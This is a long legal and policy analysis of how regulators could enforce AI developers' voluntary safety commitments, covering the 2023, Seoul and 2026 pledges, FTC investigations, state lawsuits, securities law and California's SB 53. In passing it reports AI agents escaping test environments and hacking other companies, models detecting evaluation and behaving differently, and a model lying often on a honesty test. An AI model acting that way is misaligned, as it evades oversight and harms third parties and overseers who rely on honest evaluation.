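# How Regulators Can Enforce AI Companies' Safety Commitments and Secure Access for Evaluators

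## What AI companies have promised and how far they have kept it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised governments and customers that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them too, share what they learn, and hold back any model they cannot make safe. Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning no statute required the company to make them. A voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, so whether anyone can enforce it depends on other law, contracts, and the commitment's exact wording.

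A company might announce that outside experts will test each new model before release, then release one without waiting for them because a rival is about to launch and the testers need three more weeks. Who could object, and on what legal ground?

The government gave nothing in exchange for the promise, so it probably has no contract to sue on, and a White House announcement is not a regulation. The testers can complain in public, but without a signed agreement they have no right to access the model. A customer or an investor who relied on the announcement might have a claim, but would have to show more than a broken promise. A consumer-protection agency could argue that the announcement misled the public. Where a statute requires companies to publish and follow safety rules, a regulator could act on the breach itself, provided the company had included the promise in those published rules.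 The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission are among those investigating alleged harms from AI with growing vigour, but they can act on a broken promise only if breaking it also violates some law.

### Terms, and what a regulator may want

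A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, though each law sets its own threshold. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, once with the developer's protections on and once with them off. An evaluator is a person or organization, public or private, that runs such tests from outside the developer's own teams.

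An audit is an independent check of whether a company did what its own rules, a standard or a law says. An evaluator tests the model itself and may find, for example, that it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. An auditor checks whether the company ran the promised test on the version it released and acted on the result as it had said it would. Passing or failing an audit therefore doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous.

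Outside evaluators can learn more about a model when they have more access to it. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access also covers the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour), its code or its internal state. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

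A regulator may want three things from a company: conduct that matches its promise, access to check that conduct, and action on what the checks find. A company can provide some of these without the others. In the plain case above, the conduct failed. But if the company had let the testers in, and they had found that the model could guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid, the company could have released it anyway and still kept its promise, because it had promised only a test and said nothing about the result. And if a company claims to have run the tests but shows nobody the records, no one outside can tell whether it kept its promise.

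Rost uses a similar division, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an organisation is accountable only if others can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost also regards companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that in practice governs the most capable systems today, which is a reason to read them closely even though none has the force of law.

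### The promises, from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies undertook to do:

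- have internal and external testers attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities and societal risks, among others;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
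- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on safety tests;
- do research on societal risks;
- apply AI to large social problems and support public education about it.

The companies said that they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The scope of this text would have made it difficult to enforce. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 fell outside it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model, so even a company far behind the leaders was committed to testing each improvement. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance with either version. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, says in *Trump's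 AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) that the drafters knew pledges alone would not be enough, which is why President Biden followed them with an executive order. President Trump overrode the order after he took office, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed the next large set of commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, they agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and again at deployment, and accepted that they might have to abandon a model they could not build or deploy safely. None of the eight earlier commitments obliged a company to stop work on a model.

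Each company was to decide the details of when to stop and publish them in a safety framework, a document that lists which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea a year before the Seoul summit, and a first framework went into trial use in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Also in 2023, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to support the request. By March 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks.

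Most of these documents follow an if-then pattern. If tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place or halt. In an earlier edition of its survey, METR found that the three frameworks it then compared set conditions for halting development and deployment and specified when evaluations should happen. The companies expressed only an intention to explore outside oversight, and they reserved the right to update the documents as their understanding of the risks grew.

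Each company writes its own safety rules, runs the tests, interprets the results and may amend the rules. Not every signatory of the Seoul commitments had finished its rules by the February 2025 deadline. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on records from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reports that xAI met the deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders. A more complete version came six months late. xAI had voluntarily accepted the deadline by signing, but the Seoul text set no penalty for missing it.

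The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they meet duties already imposed by statute. The latest American commitment is not tied to a statute. On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names several people who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder,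 Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the commitments made in 2023 and in Seoul.

The accord has four layers, whose wording Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* gives almost in full:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems.
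2. An internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole, receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they bring up.

The companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, although press accounts often introduce them with "must" or "required". Connor Martin used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government's committee on foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he says that in his old job, any government lawyer would have struck out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that such a sentence is false.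 He finds "will" only where the companies say that they will meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings among competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

One sentence near the end of the accord is firmer. The signatories wrote that, whether or not a law requires the controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Anyone treating the accord as a promise to the public would start with that sentence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the companies' duties clear and suggests that the FTC could punish a company that fails to meet them. Whether it could is a question of consumer-protection law. Martin's reading of the four layers seems better than Cato's, but Cato has a point about the sentence quoted here.

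The accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no certification, as the National Law Review observes. It also sets no deadline for companies to put any layer in place. The signatories did not define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, and nothing obliges them to publish the audit results. The Cato Institute adds that nobody has the job of deciding whether controls are "robust", and that a new company that never signed the accord is not bound by it.

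In 2023 the companies promised to share information with governments and report to the public. Under the 2026 accord, reports go only as far as the company's board. The accord therefore offers regulators less access than the 2023 promises did, although the external auditor and board committee are new. Sanger also credits the companies with committing to place outside experts inside the development process with power to raise the alarm. Some companies have said similar things elsewhere, but the accord refers only to partnering with an auditor or evaluator.

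The Trump administration also has a separate framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it met the leading companies about the rules in early August. By mid-October it had still not released the document, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not check companies' conduct against it.

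### How companies did on the 2023 commitments

The accord is too recent for anyone to have measured companies' conduct under it. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the conduct of all 16 signatories under the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, each a phrase taken from the White House text. A company earned a point if it had itself published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it did what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

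The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business was already closer to the commitments.

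Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits the other figures, because three companies earned two of the three available points and the remaining two can have earned no more than one each. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the second-lowest average, 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. The researchers found this surprising, since a company that offers a bounty has good reason to advertise it. Labelling of AI-generated content scored highest, at 92.2%, but many companies got those points because they make no audio or image models.

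Single indicators tell a regulator more than the averages do.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks named | 2 |
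| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' capabilities, which it would do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government, through memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) direct access to their models for risk assessment. They were also the only companies to show tests across all the risk areas in the text.

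These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is only indirect evidence of what they did. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting, and they have fair reasons to keep quiet about how they guard model weights, so a company that scored zero may still have followed good practice. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step even where a company's other conduct pointed in the opposite direction. Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some phrases in the commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were too vague to score with much confidence. The study also has no comparison with what the companies would have done without signing, so it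 cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

An earlier, less rigorous check had much the same results. Wang and colleagues report that a year after the first seven companies signed, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. There was more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research than of information sharing or public reporting.

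Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, fit the kind of company that signs them, and be publicly verifiable, for example through a report from each signatory six months later. The signatories of the 2026 accord did not promise such a report.

### Disputed readings and rewritten promises

Even precise commitments need interpreting, and Gallagher describes three disputes in which the company interpreted its own. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it had classed as "High" for cybersecurity. In Gallagher's reading of OpenAI's framework, that class calls for safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards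 were required only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body was responsible for settling the question before release.

The dispute with Google was about whether a product was new. Google's framework provides for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. That same month, Google released a version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had done additional ones. A week afterwards, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher's inference that users had been running the newer model all along is plausible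 but unconfirmed.

xAI had the clearest rule of the three. In August 2025 it said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Gallagher writes as a critic and selected her cases, and at least the first two are open to dispute. Anthropic's case does not depend on a disputed interpretation, because the company changed the text of its policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

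People at Anthropic gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that finding a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, which created great pressure to declare that the model lacked the capability. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

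Kaplan's reason supports rules that bind every developer, since a company loses less by pausing when its rivals must pause too. Karnofsky's reason is harder for a regulator to address, because a company that must stop whenever its own tests show danger has a motive not to find any. A fine for failing to stop would strengthen that motive unless somebody else ran the tests or checked them.

Companies should arguably be able to revise their frameworks, because they wrote the early ones with little experience, and a rule that nobody could correct might protect against the wrong danger. But Anthropic needed nobody's consent to remove its most demanding promise. According to Gallagher, the promise also had no legal force under California's SB 53, because Anthropic had published a separate, thinner document to comply with that law. From February 2026, a regulator who wanted to hold the company to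 a pause had no current text to cite. The regulator could still examine whether Anthropic had followed the old policy while it applied, and what the public had been entitled to believe during that time.

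## Using consumer-protection law against broken safety promises

In the United States, consumer-protection law largely determines what the public is entitled to believe about a company's conduct. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and it applies even to false statements that no law required the company to make. A developer may therefore have deceived its customers if it advertised outside testing and then skipped it, but not if it never mentioned the testing.

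*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye on the 2023 White House commitments, applies this reasoning to AI pledges. It argues from precedent that the FTC can act on a broken promise in a privacy policy, blog post or public forum, including a promise to follow a voluntary scheme. The FTC brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. An AI case would be harder, because in many of those cases the company's certification had lapsed and the FTC could check that against a list. Kelley Drye also acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

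### What the FTC would have to prove

The FTC's 1983 policy statement sets out three elements of a deceptive practice: there must be a representation or omission, it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Two promises show how much depends on wording. xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test, but its own coding model exceeded that limit a week later. The 2026 accord's sentence on internal controls and outside audits reads, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The FTC has announced no case over either promise, so the analysis here is a prediction.

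xAI made its representation directly, in a document that it published under its own name. The accord is less straightforward, because the executives signed it at the White House and addressed it to no customer in particular. Kelley Drye did not regard the same setting as an obstacle in 2023, since senior officials of the companies had affirmed the principles in public and some companies then posted them on their own websites. An FTC lawyer would probably look for places where a signatory repeated the accord to customers, in a blog post or a sales brochure, and build the case on those.

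The FTC can show that a statement is likely to mislead without proving that the company meant to deceive or that anybody believed it. It looks at the "net impression", the overall message that an ordinary consumer would take away, and Kelley Drye contrasts this consumer with a contracts lawyer. Someone who read xAI's rule would probably conclude that no xAI model on sale lies more than half the time on MASK, but one did, by xAI's own figure. A case would depend on whether the framework had made clear to its readers the exception that xAI later claimed for coding models.

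A consumer who read the accord might conclude that independent auditors check these companies' controls. The accord would mislead that consumer if a signatory had hired no auditor and had no plan to hire one. But a signatory that was still looking for an auditor could say it remained committed, because the accord sets no deadline for hiring one. The Cato Institute's suggestion that the FTC could punish a company for failing to meet the accord therefore seems right only for a company that does almost nothing to meet it.

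Materiality is the hardest element to prove for safety promises in general. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though a company can try to rebut this. A software firm choosing a coding model has an obvious reason to care how often it lies, but it is more doubtful that anyone chooses a chatbot because its maker has a board committee on safety. Opinion polls help only a little. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, but people who share that concern may still choose a chatbot on price or convenience. A company's own market research may be better evidence, if it shows that safety claims bring in customers.

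A dated, specific promise differs from a "should" mainly in what an investigator has to prove. Suppose one company writes, "From 1 January, an outside evaluator will have three weeks with every new model before we release it." To show that this was false, an investigator needs the dates when the evaluator received the model and when the company released it. Another company writes, "Every developer should let outsiders test its models." That is an opinion, which the company can hold sincerely while letting nobody in. The investigator would have to prove what the company's leaders believed, or find advertisements that turned the opinion into a claim about the company's own practice. The net-impression test allows the second approach, but that approach requires more evidence and is easier to dispute.

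### From a demand for documents to a penalty

An FTC case usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. The agency can issue one before filing any lawsuit, and the recipient can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw it. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC sent one to OpenAI in 2023, in an investigation of whether the company had put people's reputations and data at risk. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, the requests included all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities or accuracy of OpenAI's products, everything the company had told people about their risks and limitations, and any research on how consumers understood them. These requests closely match the three elements, since the advertisements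 show what the company represented, and the consumer research bears on whether it misled people and whether the claims mattered to them.

If the evidence is strong enough, the commissioners vote to issue a complaint, either before the agency's own administrative judge or in federal court. Most companies settle by agreeing to a consent order, in which they usually admit no wrongdoing but accept binding duties, often for 20 years. If a company later breaks the order, the government can sue for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation.

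A first deception usually brings no civil penalty, because Section 5 sets none for deception itself. Congress wrote a very broad prohibition and left the FTC to apply it case by case, so the first order in effect defines what the company must not do, and the company faces a penalty only if it violates that order. The FTC can seek penalties immediately, however, if the company broke a specific rule or statute, such as the one on children's online privacy, or knew that the FTC had already condemned the same conduct in a litigated case. No FTC rule of this kind covers promises about testing AI models.

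For decades the FTC partly made up for this by asking federal courts to make companies repay what they had gained. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Lower courts had ordered a payday lender, Scott Tucker, and his companies to pay $1.27 billion under Section 13(b) of the Act. The justices held unanimously that this section, which lets the FTC seek a permanent injunction against future conduct, does not authorize courts to order repayment for past conduct. The FTC can still obtain refunds under Section 19. But if the company broke no specific rule, the agency must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company with an arguable reading of its own framework, as OpenAI claimed to have when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, would have a fair chance of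 defeating such a claim.

### The Facebook precedent

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users, chiefly by telling them they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Two of the eight charges resemble a dispute over AI commitments. The FTC alleged that Facebook had falsely claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" programme and to comply with Safe Harbor. Facebook settled and paid nothing. The order, which became final in August 2012, forbade further misrepresentations about privacy and required Facebook to set up a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years for 20 years.

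The assessments were a weak check. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm that did them, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were operating effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data from an app developer. The affair became widely known only through press reports in March 2018, and the FTC then investigated whether Facebook had broken the order.

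In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which required a privacy committee of independent directors and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter. The new assessor had to base its findings on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and could not rely mainly on what managers told it. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement three to two, and both dissenters thought it too lenient.

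Facebook's order and the 2026 accord both include an outside assessor and a board committee, but the government can fine Facebook for neglecting them. An order against an AI company could go further by naming the tests the company must run, giving the assessor access to unreleased models and test records, and letting the FTC reject an assessor who was too close to the company. Such an order is one of the few ways an American agency can get an outsider lasting access to a developer without new legislation. The process is also slow. Seven years passed between Facebook's first order and its penalty, and frontier developers now replace their best models several times a year.

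### The investigation of 2026

With AI developers, the FTC has publicly reached only the first of these stages. On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had begun the investigation before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so it was not simply a response to that summer's incidents.

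The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News but would not discuss them. The reported mix of documents suggests a deception case, in which the FTC would have to compare what each company told the public with what it knew. It is not publicly known whether the FTC is also asking about safety frameworks or White House commitments.

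On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing the same day and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. As of 4 November, the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). It had sent its first demand to OpenAI more than three years earlier.

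Both companies had used METR to analyse incidents involving their agents, so it may know things that they have not published. The FTC Act largely exempts genuine non-profits from Section 5, but a civil investigative demand can go to anyone who holds relevant evidence, so the FTC could demand evidence from METR without investigating METR itself. Curi's source said in October that demands to third-party organisations would follow later, but press reports have not shown that METR has received one. The FTC has a good reason to ask, because an outside evaluator's records can show whether a company described its tests accurately. But if working with a developer exposes a small organisation to expensive legal demands, fewer organisations may take the work, and developers may tell them less.

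Some critics doubt that the FTC is acting independently. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, as saying that people should take the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". She cited Ferguson's statement that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to bear this out. None of this makes the demands unlawful, but an agency that can choose which broken promises to pursue could use that power to punish particular companies, and vague promises give it more room to do so.

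Khan and Ferguson both question the claim that the AI systems went rogue. Ferguson told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. Khan said that chief executives were describing agents as "going rogue" even though reports indicated that the companies had known their systems could behave this way. A deception case does not require proof of intent, but evidence of what the companies knew would help show that their public assurances were misleading, and would matter a great deal in a claim for refunds under Section 19.

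### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. They enforce state laws that resemble Section 5, and many of those laws allow civil penalties for a first violation, which avoids the main weakness of the federal route. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly, causing harms that include suicides and aid to mass shooters.

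Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Associated Press counted "at least eight" states in *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Each attorney general filed a separate suit in the state's own courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), though some press accounts describe a single joint suit. All eight states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

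Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, and that some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, that it had introduced protections for different ages and that it would keep improving its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

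These suits concern general assurances to users more than the promises in a safety framework. They could still affect framework promises, because the courts may have to decide when "safe" is a factual claim that evidence can disprove and when it is only sales talk. If "safe" can be a factual claim, a promise to run a named test before release should easily qualify as one.

The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that one remedy the states want is a court order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. A court normally fits its order to the violation, and misleading parents about a chatbot has little to do with self-improving models. The states would probably need a separate legal ground for this order, and a judge would still have to decide what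 counts as showing alignment.

### Safety promises to investors

A safety promise can also mislead people who buy a company's shares. Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule, prohibits a company from making a materially false statement in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, or from leaving out a fact when the omission makes its other statements misleading. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, while private investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The law is stricter for the registration statement that a company files before listing, because investors can sue the company over a material falsehood without proving intent.

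Facebook is again the precedent. In 2019, on the day the FTC announced its settlement, the SEC announced that Facebook would pay $100 million for misleading investors about the same affair. Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. The SEC could seek this penalty for a first violation, without an earlier order.

The same distinction between a possible risk and a known event matters for AI companies. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing covers risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Such warnings protect the company if the risk later materialises, but they would not protect it if it had already released a model without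 finishing the evaluation and still described this as only a possibility.

Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic commits to having outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. If he is right, investors now have a version of the evaluator promise in a document that carries legal liability. Statements made after the filing also count. On 30 November, two weeks after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had decided to delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. The company's records would show whether it delayed the training.

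However, securities law protects investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. If a company quietly skips a safety test, releases its model early and earns more as a result, its shareholders may have no loss to sue over. They are more likely to sue after an accident or scandal has lowered the share price, when the harm has already happened.

### Objections to the approach

Companies can avoid liability for broken promises by promising less. The words "believe" and "should" in the accord seem chosen with this in mind, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause several months before the FTC's investigation became public. The FTC had brought no case over a frontier-safety promise when either happened, so companies weaken their promises even without enforcement. They also have reasons to keep making some, since business customers ask about safety and governments press for commitments.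 But consumer law lets a company promise nothing, and only a statute that requires a published framework can change that.

Enforcement may also punish candour. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many of the incidents themselves, and then received demands for documents about them. The best evidence against xAI is a score it published itself. Companies that see this may test and publish less. In principle the law of deception favours disclosure, because a company that tells customers about a bad result before they buy has not misled them about it. The disincentive arises when a disclosure reveals that an earlier promise was false. An agency could reduce it by treating prompt, voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lighter order and concealment as a reason for a heavier one. If the law required companies to report incidents, the agency could also rely less on what they choose to reveal.

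The free-speech objection is serious, but it applies mainly to a different use of Section 5. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which steering a model away from accurate answers towards undisclosed ideological aims could count as deceiving consumers. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three free-expression and digital-rights groups, argued that this would violate the First Amendment. The FTC would have to judge which answers were accurate to enforce such a policy, and the groups compared this to an agency making newspapers change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. They also warned that a vague policy would let officials informally pressure developers.

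The same groups accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' security representations and marketing claims. A promise to test a model is a similar kind of claim, since the FTC can establish whether the test took place without judging anything the model wrote. Even xAI's MASK rule, which is about lying, only requires the FTC to compare a published score with a published threshold.

A company might still argue that its safety framework is a contribution to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument about its public statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court rejected it in 2002 and treated the statements as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without deciding, so the question remains open nationally. A framework that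 a company cites in its sales material would be easier to treat as commercial speech than a pledge that it signed at the White House but never used in sales material.

The biggest mismatch between consumer law and frontier AI is that the people harmed may not be the customers who were misled. The break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on whether it believed OpenAI's marketing, and the victims of an attack on a power grid might never have used the model behind it. Deception law can help such victims indirectly. If a company misled its customers about its safeguards, the FTC can obtain an order requiring it to maintain them, which benefits everyone. But the claim must have been likely to matter to customers, and any refunds would go to those customers, not to the victims.

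Section 5 also forbids unfair practices, even if the company made no false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security, and people whose records an AI agent stole could plausibly count as injured consumers in such a case. Damage to a government system or a large company would be harder to present as injury to consumers. The states have also alleged that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health, which avoids this problem because a nuisance claim does not require the injured person to have been anyone's customer.

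## Laws that give force to companies' own safety frameworks

Consumer law covers only the promises a company chooses to make. California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A developer that violates its framework is therefore breaking the law, even if no customer has read it.

The other two states modelled their laws on California's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" matter most because, if California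 had required only publication, a company could have ignored its framework and faced a claim only when it misled somebody about it.

Legislators noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. They therefore made the practice compulsory and left most of the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims. Some of the report's contributors now have a stake in how the law works. One has since joined Anthropic, an adviser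 has joined OpenAI, and another works at the California office that receives incident reports.

### From a framework clause to a lawsuit

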